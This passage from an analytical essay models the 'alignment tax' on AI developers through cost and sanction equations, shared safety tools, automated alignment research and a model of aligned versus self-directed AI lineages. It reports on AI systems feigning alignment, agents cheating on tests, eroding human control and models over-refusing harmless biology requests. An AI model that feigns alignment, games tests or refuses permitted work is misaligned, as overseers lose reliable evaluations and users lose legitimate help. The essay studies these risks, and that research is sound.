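The fourth view is that money and effort should go into lowering the alignment tax itself. A fine works only if an inspector finds the violation, proves it and has the legal power to collect, and a penalty for broken promises doesn't apply to a developer that never promises anything. That developer might still use a free testing toolkit because it saves work. Lowering the alignment tax can also influence developers in any country, including countries whose governments don't intend to fine them.

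In the equation D = qF − c, lowering the cost of safety has the same effect as raising the expected sanction by the same amount, so the case for cheaper safety rests on two other arguments. The first is that heavy penalties can favour pretence. In Lo and Zhao's example, if the cost of real compliance falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while the cost of looking aligned stays at 0.15, the upper limit on useful penalties disappears and the lower limit falls from about 0.123 to 0.062. The second is that safety may become cheaper as more developers adopt it, because they can share the tools.

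### A cost that falls as others join

Suppose the first constrained developer has to write its own tests and build its own filters, at a total cost of 10. As others join, they share this work, and the cost to each falls in a straight line:

c(x) = 10 − 6x

At full adoption, each developer still gives up 4, for example because it releases its models later. The table shows the advantage of being constrained with no sanction, with a regulator that catches 15% of violators and fines them 40 (an expected sanction of 6), and with the mutual policing from the earlier example (an expected sanction of 20x).

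| Constrained share x | Safety cost c(x) | D, no sanction | D, regulator | D, mutual policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | −10 | −4 | −10 |
| 25% | 8.5 | −8.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| 50% | 7 | −7 | −1 | +3 |
| 75% | 5.5 | −5.5 | +0.5 | +9.5 |
| 100% | 4 | −4 | +2 | +16 |

Without a sanction, constrained developers lose share however common they are, and a defector gains 4 even when everyone else is constrained. Falling costs alone would make safety stable only if safety's cost fell below zero, but they can make a weak regulator effective. An expected sanction of 6 could not keep developers constrained if safety always cost 10. With falling costs, D = 6x − 4, so constraint sustains itself once more than two thirds of developers have adopted it. Under mutual policing, D = 26x − 10, and the critical share falls from 50% to about 38%. Raising the fine from 40 to 52 would have lowered it by the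 same amount.

How soon the savings arrive matters as much as their size. Suppose that 6 of the 10 points pay for a test suite whose cost users split equally. One developer alone pays 10, two pay 7 each, three pay 6 and four pay 5.5. In an industry of 20, the same weak regulator then needs only four constrained developers, rather than the 14 needed in the straight-line case. If a government or charity pays for the whole suite and gives it away, each developer pays 4 from the start and constraint can spread from a single firm. Other savings come late, such as those from a safety label, which is worth little until most customers recognize it. Nobody has measured which pattern fits AI.

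### Increasing returns and lock-in

Economists have studied this structure in competing technologies. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of steam, electric and gasoline engines, which competed to power the first cars. Each improved as more people used it, because experience led to more reliable designs. If all buyers want the same thing, the first buyer chooses whichever technology is currently better, and the resulting improvement gives the next buyer even more reason to choose it. The other technology never gets started, even if it would have been better after equal use. A subsidy too small to close the whole gap between them doesn't help the neglected technology.

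Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, then lets adopters have different preferences. Suppose that half of all developers sell to hospitals and banks and gain 5 points more from careful practices than from fast ones, while the other half gain 5 points more from fast ones. Each adopter makes a practice worth 0.5 points more to the next. If fast practices ever lead by more than ten adopters, even developers that sell to hospitals and banks do better with them, so everyone chooses them from then on. Careful practices can lock in the same way, and which practice does so first depends on the order in which developers happen to choose. Arthur concludes that the outcome may be inefficient and hard to change with standard taxes or subsidies. Expectations can make the problem worse, because people prefer the technology they think others will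 choose.

The comparison with AI safety is imperfect because both technologies in Arthur's model improve with use, whereas c(x) always starts from 10. If developers keep refining fast, unconstrained methods while safety tools go unused, the starting gap could grow to 12 or 15, which should worry supporters of this view. Any lock-in is probably weaker, though, because an AI developer can change its testing practices with the next model, while Arthur's buyers keep whatever they choose.

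### What developers already share

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a toolkit for testing AI models, in May 2024. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and a companion collection has over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR, another independent evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments also use the toolkit.

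These users mostly inspect developers, so Inspect also makes enforcement cheaper. If tools cut the cost of each investigation by a third, the overstretched regulator in the earlier example could carry out six a year instead of four on the same budget. Six a year was enough to move its industry to compliance.

Petri is more directly useful to developers because it automates work that researchers otherwise do by hand. One AI model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for deception and other misbehaviour. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company has since handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that rivals will regard the results as neutral.

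MLCommons, an industry association, runs a shared set of safety tests called AILuminate. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 test prompts and 109 tested models. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a service that will let developers practise on its tests before release, take an official test and receive a risk label that buyers can compare.

ROOST, a nonprofit, gives online platforms and developers free safety software for filtering and moderation. It began in February 2025 with $28 million, according to François in *Launching ROOST*. Shen reports in *Osprey 1.1.0* that ROOST's investigation tool, Osprey, processes more than 50 million events a day at organizations such as Bluesky and Discord. ROOST also maintains a collection of open safety models, which Mistral and Roblox joined in 2026.

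Developers save effort by sharing warnings as well as software. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the leading AI companies support, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* says members have since shared collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. It also says the Forum plans to try such exchanges with companies outside its membership.

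Such sharing can conflict with enforcement. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a developer formally notifies an authority that something has gone wrong. The slides advise against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. A company that expects to be fined after warning its peers will send fewer warnings, and everyone's costs will rise.

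Common standards can also save money, but only if there aren't too many of them. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which gain more from a track gauge when more connecting lines use it. If half of developers follow one standard and half follow another, and the two share nothing, each developer's cost is 7 instead of the 4 it would be under a single standard. An expected sanction of 6 would then be too small to keep firms constrained, even if all of them started out that way.

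Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan another standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) compares it to FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the companies intend to run it without government oversight and hope to start by early 2027. Whether the new body lowers costs depends partly on whether it adopts existing tests or writes its own.

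Most of these figures count users rather than savings. The months of work Apollo avoided are the closest to a measured reduction in cost, but Apollo isn't a developer.

### Automated safety research

Research by AI agents now provides more direct evidence that costs can fall. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying jailbreaks. Five agents worked on one failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and shared the result with the other agents.

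Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The agents therefore couldn't make a model safe by making it less useful, which would have shifted the burden of safety from development to performance. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original safety score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size.

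Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven failures that the researchers addressed. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, excluding the GPUs and the models that supervised them. A human researcher at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours. The contest was uneven, since the agents could try about 150 methods and the humans couldn't revise theirs. But the result of a fairer contest would hardly matter for the alignment tax, because being able to try so many methods so cheaply is what lowers it.

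In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. Anthropic has published the code for its automated researchers, as it did for earlier agents such as the one in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), so rivals can use them too.

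These savings apply to failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each experiment takes much longer. They worry that capabilities could therefore improve faster than alignment. If automated research improves unconstrained products faster than it lowers the cost of safety, the alignment tax rises even though safety research costs less.

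### Who pays for the tools

Shared tools are themselves a public good. Suppose a tool costs 5 to build and reduces every constrained developer's safety cost from 10 to 4. If nobody builds it, each loses 10. If one developer builds it, that developer loses 9 and the other constrained developers lose 4. Each developer is therefore better off building the tool than going without it, but better off still if someone else builds it. The builder is like the rewarders in the race model, who helped ordinary safe teams and got no help in return.

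The budgets of existing bodies suggest that this is a real problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $3 million in 2025, although the Forum's board includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The associated AI Safety Fund raised $12 million, partly from philanthropists, and had awarded over $9 million by November 2025. MLCommons asks for more funding on its website. ROOST started with more money, but Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* pointed out that Meta, Reddit and Snap were absent, which could prevent its software from becoming a common standard.

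Supporters can answer that companies often give away tools they have already built for themselves. Petri came from Anthropic, Osprey came from Discord, and OpenAI worked with ROOST to release gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that checks content against a policy the user supplies. Releasing such a tool costs far less than building it, and outside users may improve it. Free riding is also less harmful here than in enforcement, because one person's use of the software doesn't leave less for others. But companies build what they need, which may not be what the public needs most. François (2025), in *ROOST in Review*, noted that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, were still missing. Governments can fill such gaps, as Britain did with Inspect.

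### When everyone relies on the same tool

A shared test can also mislead all its users at once. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AILuminate rated several leading models "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but all the models tested did worse when testers tried to jailbreak them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research may also create false confidence, by producing convincing results with serious errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Developers that all use the same agents would probably share those errors.

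Suppose a test misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If 20 developers with similar models rely on it, there is a 10% chance that all of them release the flaw. If they instead use three independent tests with the same miss rate and warn each other about what they find, the chance that all three tests miss it is 0.1%. Supporters can therefore recommend that developers share software and warnings but use different tests, which is possible with Inspect because it runs many different evaluations. The drawback is that fewer users share the cost of each test.

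Compliance can also break down if developers discover that their shared safety tool doesn't work. If each has to build a replacement, the cost of safety rises from 4 back to 10 for all of them at once. That exceeds the expected sanction of 6, so developers start dropping their safety constraints, even if all of them had complied before, and this continues until somebody repairs the tool.

Widely available tests also make it easier to look safe. In the study by Chen and colleagues, monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and ten of these involved training data that copied the format of a test. In Lo and Zhao's model, if shared tools cut the cost of real compliance to 0.05 but also cut the cost of looking aligned to 0.07, penalties above 0.21 favour pretence again. Secret tests are the obvious defence. MLCommons plans to use private benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark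 from their agents.

### When a small lead wins everything

Cheaper safety helps much less in a race for a single prize. If better tools reduced the speed advantage of unsafe teams in the model by Han and colleagues from 50% to 10%, the disaster probability above which selection favours safety would fall only from 0.78 to about 0.70, because the unsafe team would still finish first and take the whole prize. The probability above which safety is better for the teams collectively would fall further, from 0.33 to 0.09. The dilemma zone between these two thresholds would grow because the teams would have less to gain from speed but just as much reason to fear losing. Cheaper safety helps more in an ordinary market, where a slightly slower developer loses only some of its customers.

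### Paying the first adopters

Even in an ordinary market, the first adopters pay the most for safety. For example, 20 developers might each face a safety cost of c(x) = 10 − 6x, where x is the share of developers who are constrained, and an expected sanction of 6 for being unsafe. A government could pay each constrained developer just enough to cover the part of this cost that exceeds the expected sanction.

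| Constrained developers | Safety cost for each | Subsidy each needs | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 7.9 | 1.9 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 13 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 14 | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |

The subsidy must be slightly larger than these amounts for constraint to spread. The annual bill peaks at around 13 and ends when the fourteenth developer joins. The government can stop paying then because of the combination of falling costs and a modest penalty. If the cost stayed at 10, the government would have to pay 4 to each of the 20 developers, or 80 a year, for as long as it wanted them to remain constrained. The bill would also be 80 a year if costs fell but there was no penalty.

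Arthur's argument implies that a subsidy can achieve nothing if it is too small. A payment of 2 to each constrained developer lowers the critical share from two thirds to one third, which is enough for an industry that is already 40% constrained but not for one that is just starting. A government with limited funds might do better to support one group of developers fully than to give every developer a little, provided the group is large enough to lower costs for the rest.

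Free tools and computing time for safety tests are harder to abuse than cash, because a developer that doesn't intend to test its models gains little from a test suite. But they don't compensate a developer for releasing later or turning away customers, and those may be the losses that remain when the tools are free.

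## The view that enforcers lose strength against those they sanction

The fifth view starts from the fact that the losses that remain when safety tools are free also slow a developer's growth. In the examples so far, a penalty of 40 has the same effect however long the contest lasts. If unconstrained actors grow faster than whoever sanctions them, a penalty that deters them today will eventually stop doing so, even if laws and inspections stay as strict. On this view, enforcement can protect safety only temporarily.

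### How long a sanction lasts

Under mutual policing, a lone violator among constrained developers faced an expected sanction of nearly 20, twice the safety cost of 10. Suppose that the sanction's force depends on how large the enforcers are compared with the violator. This is plausible for a boycott, because losing one partner's business matters less to a company as it outgrows that partner. If the violator's growth rate exceeds the enforcers' by g, the expected sanction after t years is

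20 × e^(−gt)

It equals the safety cost when 20 × e^(−gt) = 10, which gives

t = ln(2)/g ≈ 0.69/g

The sanction stops deterring after about seven years if the gap is 10% a year, and after two if it is 35%. In general, an initial sanction S deters for ln(S/c)/g years.

| Initial expected sanction (safety cost 10) | Gap of 10% a year | Gap of 35% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.8 years | 0.5 years |
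| 20 | 6.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 40 | 13.9 years | 4.0 years |

Each doubling of the penalty or halving of the safety cost adds only seven years in the first case and two in the second. If the safety cost keeps falling at a rate of at least g, as supporters of cheaper safety hope, the sanction never drops below that cost.

A small difference in spending can produce a gap of 10% a year. In Lo and Zhao's earlier example, the AI lineage that spent 5% of its resources per cycle on serving humans fell behind by about 10% a year. If it spent 16%, the gap would be about 35%.

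### Where the growth gap comes from

The derivation's main weakness is that it assumes the gap. A violator that loses 20 to sanctions and saves 10 has less to invest than its constrained rivals, so it should grow more slowly, and their sanctions should hurt it more each year. It pulls ahead only if the enforcers' size relative to it has already fallen below half its starting level. Relative strength therefore has a critical level, as the constrained share does. Peer enforcement that begins well above that level weakens only if the violator grows for some other reason, such as a better product, richer investors or years of undetected violations.

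The argument fits a public regulator better, because a regulator isn't in the race. If its budget grows by 5% a year and the industry by 40%, the gap in growth rates is 35 percentage points whether or not developers comply. Once the expected sanction falls below 10, every developer gains by dropping its safety constraints, including those that have always complied. The regulator would not be able to see this coming from their past behaviour.

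Both versions assume that a sanction's force depends on relative size, which need not be true of a state with courts and police. A tax office can collect from a company much richer than itself, because a court can order the company's bank to pay. A fine fixed in dollars loses force as its target grows, but a fine set as a percentage of revenue does not. Size matters more for detection, because an agency with 50 inspectors may be able to examine a developer that releases two models a year but be unable to keep up if that developer releases 20.

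### Withholding help from AI systems

The most detailed model of this kind of decay is in a November 2026 paper by Lo and Zhao. Its main sanction is withholding help. AI systems of the same lineage share software and hardware, so one failure can disable all of them, and people then decide which to restore. A failure occurs in any cycle with probability p. People restore an aligned system with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Serving humans uses a share c of a system's resources in normal cycles, but it makes people more likely to restore the system after a failure.

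The lineage that grows fastest in the long run therefore spends part of its activity on serving humans. If people help only after failures, that part is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + R)/(2s − 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. R is the lineage's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of the repair that humans provide per system. With p = 2% and c = 5%, perfect judgement by humans and no self-repair, f* is 40%. The second term shows the two ways to lose this alignment: people can judge AI systems less accurately, or the systems can need people less.

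Accurate judgement takes effort, and much of the benefit goes to people who don't make that effort. In the model, some people direct their help towards aligned systems, which Lo and Zhao call targeting, while others help indiscriminately. If both groups benefit equally from aligned AI, those who target are always worse off by the effort it takes, and selection removes them even if nearly everyone targets at first. Enforcers face the same problem with second-order free-riders, who benefit from sanctions without helping to impose them.

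Targeting has a critical share if it also brings a private benefit. The table uses the same p and c, under the assumptions that those who target never make mistakes and that each gets a private benefit of twice the cost of targeting when everybody does it.

| People who target | Chance that an aligned system gets help | Aligned activity that selection favours | Private benefit, as a multiple of the cost |
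|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0% | 0 |
| 60% | 80% | 7% | 0.4 |
| 71% | 86% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 90% | 28% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 100% | 40% | 2.0 |

More than 55% of people must target before selection favours any alignment, and more than 71% before targeting benefits the people who do it. Their benefit grows as AI becomes more important in people's lives, which lowers the share needed. But targeting can die out before that happens, because nobody gains from judging AI systems carefully while too few others do.

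A government could avoid much of this problem. In the model, habits spread because people who have them leave more descendants, but a state can tax everyone, including people who don't care about evaluation, and pay professional evaluators in its next budget. Voters or ministers might still cut the money because they see no immediate return.

### When AI systems need people less

Even if people judge perfectly, their help can be spread across too many systems to make a difference. Lo and Zhao consider a growing number of AI systems that share a fixed amount of human repair capacity. Suppose the systems can initially do 1% as much repair for themselves as humans do for them, so R = 0.01 and f* is about 39%. When there are ten times as many systems, each gets a tenth of the human help, so R rises to 0.10 and f* falls to 30%. At about 41 times the original number, selection favours zero alignment.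 A population that doubled every year would reach that size in less than six years, even if the systems got no better at repairing themselves.

This loss is permanent only if self-directed systems can keep growing without human help. If they can't, failures reduce their numbers, each survivor gets more help, and alignment can return. Help is diluted when it consists of engineers' time or replacement hardware, which are limited, but one software patch can repair every copy of a model. Lo and Zhao treat repair that way in another part of their paper.

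Lineages can also invest in their own backup systems. Lo and Zhao compare how much recovery capacity a lineage gets per unit of resources spent on serving humans or on self-repair. The aligned share drops to zero as soon as self-repair becomes the better investment, so steady technical progress could produce a sudden change in behaviour.

People's dependence on AI also matters, because they can restrict AI systems only if they can manage without them. An appendix to the paper also treats this independence as insurance, which lowers people's payoff in normal times but protects them when AI fails. In one example, full independence lowers people's payoff by 30% in normal times, complying lowers an AI system's payoff by 20%, and fully independent humans could impose a penalty of 50%. Selection favours a level of independence equal to the chance of an AI failure in a human generation, divided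 by 30%. If the chance is 15%, the level is 50% and humans can impose a penalty of 25%, which is more than an AI system loses by complying. In this example, people have less control over AI when it is more reliable. If the chance of failure falls to 6%, independence falls to 20% and the penalty to 10%, which is less than an AI system loses by complying.

### When control ends

Lo and Zhao ask what happens if humans make AI systems aligned by restricting unaligned ones, with penalties inside the range that avoids rewarding pretence, and then end the restrictions. If people then help all systems equally, the earlier 5% example applies again, and the size of aligned lineages relative to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its starting value in one human generation of 50 cycles.

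This decline could be hard to see at first. If fully aligned systems make up 99% of the population when control ends, they still make up 88% after one generation, but only 37% after two and 4% after three. An evaluator who checked the population after 25 years would find it mostly aligned and might conclude that control had been unnecessary.

Erosion is much slower if people continue to favour aligned systems. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of three such cases, the average aligned share stayed at or above 87% during the first generation, although it was falling towards long-run values of 48%, 38% and 20%. The median run took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to those values. The lowest, 20%, is below the one third that people needed to survive in that example, so some lasting alignment isn't necessarily enough. If people start to judge AI systems well only after control has ended,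 aligned lineages must first regain the share they have lost, which is a reason to build the evaluating institutions early.

Lo and Zhao acknowledge limits to their model. It assumes that copies within a lineage act independently. If they all act together, selection favours either complete alignment or none. Most of its results on how humans and AI change together assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. The model also reduces human institutions to two inherited habits and leaves out AI systems that anticipate selection or influence the people who evaluate them. It doesn't represent companies as decision-makers, although they choose which models to train and sell.

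The results are also sensitive to the parameter values. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters for lineages that can't repair themselves. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4% of them. When people also rewarded aligned systems in normal times, with resources equal to 20% of a system's usual output, the figure rose to 36.4%. With more frequent failures, better judgement, alignment that takes fewer resources and a lower survival requirement, it was 99.7%. These percentages are shares of the assumed parameter combinations, not probabilities, but they suggest that people should reward aligned systems continuously instead of waiting for an emergency.

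### Experiments with unequal punishers

Laboratory experiments give less reason for pessimism, at least about inequality itself. Diekmann and Przepiorka put participants in groups of four, where one randomly chosen member could steal half of each other member's money. Any one of the other three could punish the thief by recovering everybody's money, but paid the cost alone. In half of the groups, all three faced the same cost, and in the others, one "strong" member could punish for slightly less. From the sixteenth round, a punished thief also paid a penalty. The table shows theft rates for those rounds.

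| Group | At least one member punished | Exactly one punished | Theft rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, punishing costs more than it recovers | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| One strong member, punishing costs more than it recovers | 60% | 53% | 41% |
| Equal, punishing recovers more than it costs | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| One strong member, punishing recovers more than it costs | 81% | 66% | 21% |

Groups with a strong member punished thieves more often and wasted less effort, because the others mostly left the punishing to that member. Even a small difference in the cost of punishing was enough to settle who should do it.

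In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) varied how much players' punishment hurt its targets in a public goods game. Every punishment point cost the punisher the same amount, but in unequal groups, points from one of the four players took more from the target than points from the other three. Unequal groups were as cooperative and efficient as equal groups with the same average punishing power. Strong players punished more and earned more, but contributed about as much as the others. An earlier working paper by Nikiforakis and colleagues had reported that strong players contributed less, so the reassuring finding about contributions is not very secure.

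A group that relies on its strongest member to punish has a problem if that member is the violator. Nikiforakis and colleagues point out that a strong player faces a weaker threat from the others, and that players who see it free ride may copy it. In the public goods game described earlier, a free rider gains 12 tokens. If each token spent on punishment removes three from the target, three contributors must each spend more than 1.33 tokens to make free riding unprofitable. If the free rider instead has a punishing power of nine and the others have one each, the average is still three, but each contributor must spend more than four of the 24 tokens they earned in that round.

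Neither experiment tests what happens as the inequality grows. The experimenters fixed each player's strength, so a player who cheated didn't become harder to punish later. Diekmann and Przepiorka's thieves also couldn't resist, since one punisher always recovered the money. The results therefore support relying on one strong enforcer, such as a large cloud company, while that company follows the rules. They don't show that a group of weaker companies could discipline it, particularly if it could retaliate.

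### What evaluators have to work with

Public money for evaluating AI is increasing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for its AI Security Institute and £100 million to establish a biosecurity laboratory. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for that laboratory. Two companies whose models Britain tests may therefore contribute twice as much as the government to a public safety project. Their contribution helps the project, but they could also withdraw it.

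Independent evaluators work on a smaller scale. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. If a regulator's growth gap came entirely from technical progress, doubling the pace of that progress would halve the time before its sanctions stopped working.

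Access is a bigger constraint than staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings, so readers know evidence is missing but can't judge it themselves.

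A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full text. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential disclosure would meet the company's stated concern about rivals, so its answer to this request will be more informative than its first refusal.

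Governments also depend on developers' cooperation for testing. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. In a written answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), a Foreign Office minister said that the institute has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continues to test the most capable models before release. Both accounts can be true if developers decide case by case which models to submit. A developer could then withhold the model that most needs testing, which would lower q for that model.

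Evaluators that depend on a company don't always comply with its wishes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Companies also don't always withhold important evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. Together, the two assessments suggest that companies guard evidence more closely when it would help their competitors, but they don't establish that access is getting worse, because they covered different subjects.

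Inspectors need better methods as well as more money and access, because an inspector who can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one has a low q at any budget. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

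### What states can still withhold

The main reply to the growth argument is that states don't have to outspend developers. A developer needs chips, which come from factories that governments can regulate, and data centres, which can't easily be moved and use a great deal of electricity. It also needs permission to sell. States can sanction a developer by restricting any of these, and some of the restrictions hurt more as the developer grows.

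Exclusion from a market is the clearest case of a sanction that grows with the developer. Suppose that a country's customers provide 20% of a developer's revenue, that safety costs 10% of revenue, and that the country would catch a violation 60% of the time. The expected sanction is 12% of revenue, which is more than safety costs. If the developer becomes ten times as large, both amounts do too, and exclusion deters just as well. A government could similarly protect detection by funding the regulator through a levy on developers' revenue, so that the regulator's budget grows with the industry.

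Control over chips is less durable. A government can deny a developer new chips more easily than it can recover old ones, and better algorithms reduce the number that a developer needs. If the computing power required for a given capability halved every year, a capability that needed all of a developer's chips one year would need only half of them the next. Developers can also move their data centres to countries with weaker rules before a government acts, though a large data centre takes time to build.

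Even a government with these powers may be reluctant to use them. Closing a market to a developer also cuts off the hospitals, companies and ministries that rely on its models, and this harm grows with the developer's importance. Lo and Zhao's appendix on human independence describes the same difficulty, and developers can add to it by spending money on politics. The view is therefore more convincing as a claim about dependence than as a claim about relative size. A government that buys from several developers, and keeps staff who can do essential work without AI, can more easily threaten to exclude one of them because doing so would cause it much less damage.

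## Do today's penalties exceed what safety costs?

The examples so far have set the cost of safety at 10 and the penalty at 40, in arbitrary units. Published measurements and the first AI safety laws now allow a rough comparison in dollars. This comparison assumes a developer that has revenue of $50 billion a year and spends half of it on computing to answer customers' requests. Penalties are large enough if the expected sanction, qF, exceeds what this developer could save by dropping its safety measures.

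### How much ability safety training removes

For reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, *SAVeR²* (2026) expresses what Leike called the performance tax as a drop in score:

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it

The tax is zero if the score stays the same or rises. The name comes from *Safety Tax* (2025), which studied open models trained first for reasoning and then for safety. The reasoning training made the models less safe. The safety training made them safer again but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Of the two sets of safety examples tested, the one that restored more safety also lowered reasoning accuracy more. The paper concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training.

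Other work suggests the loss is more manageable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on human feedback made earlier models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions, but that better methods left only a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers also made small models safer without a significant loss of general ability. Careful training therefore seems to remove much of the loss, and developers pay for that training once per model.

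Lost accuracy has no fixed price, but Leike's measure, the extra computing that a safer model needs to catch up, converts it into money. For the developer in the example, each 1% of extra computing costs $250 million a year, or 0.5% of revenue. The 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive would cost $2.5 billion a year, or 5% of revenue.

### What misuse filters cost developers and buyers

Filters that check requests and answers for misuse cost money every time a customer uses the model. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) need 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation. If the older filters added 25% to the computing for each answer, the new ones add about 0.9%, or $220 million a year in the example.

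The new filters refused 0.05% of customers' requests, compared with 0.38% for the older ones. Some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower still. If revenue falls in proportion to refused requests, the developer loses $25 million a year with the new filters and would have lost $190 million with the old ones. Part of the improvement may come from better training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that including harmless topics in the training data made filters over 40% more robust, and that adding topics the filters had wrongly blocked reduced false alarms in early trials. One-time spending on training data can thus reduce the revenue a developer loses to refusals every year.

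An average over all requests doesn't show how filters and cautious models affect particular customers. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models screened 844 records of biological sequences, some of them toxins. The table shows how often each model refused to do the screening at all.

| Model | Toxin records refused | Harmless records refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
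| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Haiku 4.5 did not inconvenience biologists, but it also refused none of the toxins. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless records, so a model can be nearly as cautious as Sonnet 5 without causing most of the inconvenience.

That inconvenience affects the biologist first, and the developer loses money only if the biologist switches to a rival that refuses less often. Suppose biology brings in 2% of revenue and a quarter of those customers leave. The developer then loses $250 million a year, ten times the estimate based on the average refusal rate. If buyers had no alternative, they would bear all of the inconvenience, and it would not affect selection among developers.

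### What a delay costs

Delay could be the largest cost, but it has the least public data. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic took about two and a half people, or roughly $165,000 of labour at $150 an hour. But if a new model is otherwise ready to sell and would add $10 billion a year in revenue, each week of delay costs about $190 million. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. At that rate, a six-week delay would cost $1.15 billion, or 2.3% of revenue.

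Six weeks of lost revenue is closer to an upper estimate of the cost of testing than a typical one. Testing costs far less if it runs while the company prepares the launch, and customers may still buy the model after a delay. But a rival that releases first may keep those customers for years, and the loss would then exceed six weeks of revenue.

### What the law lets regulators collect

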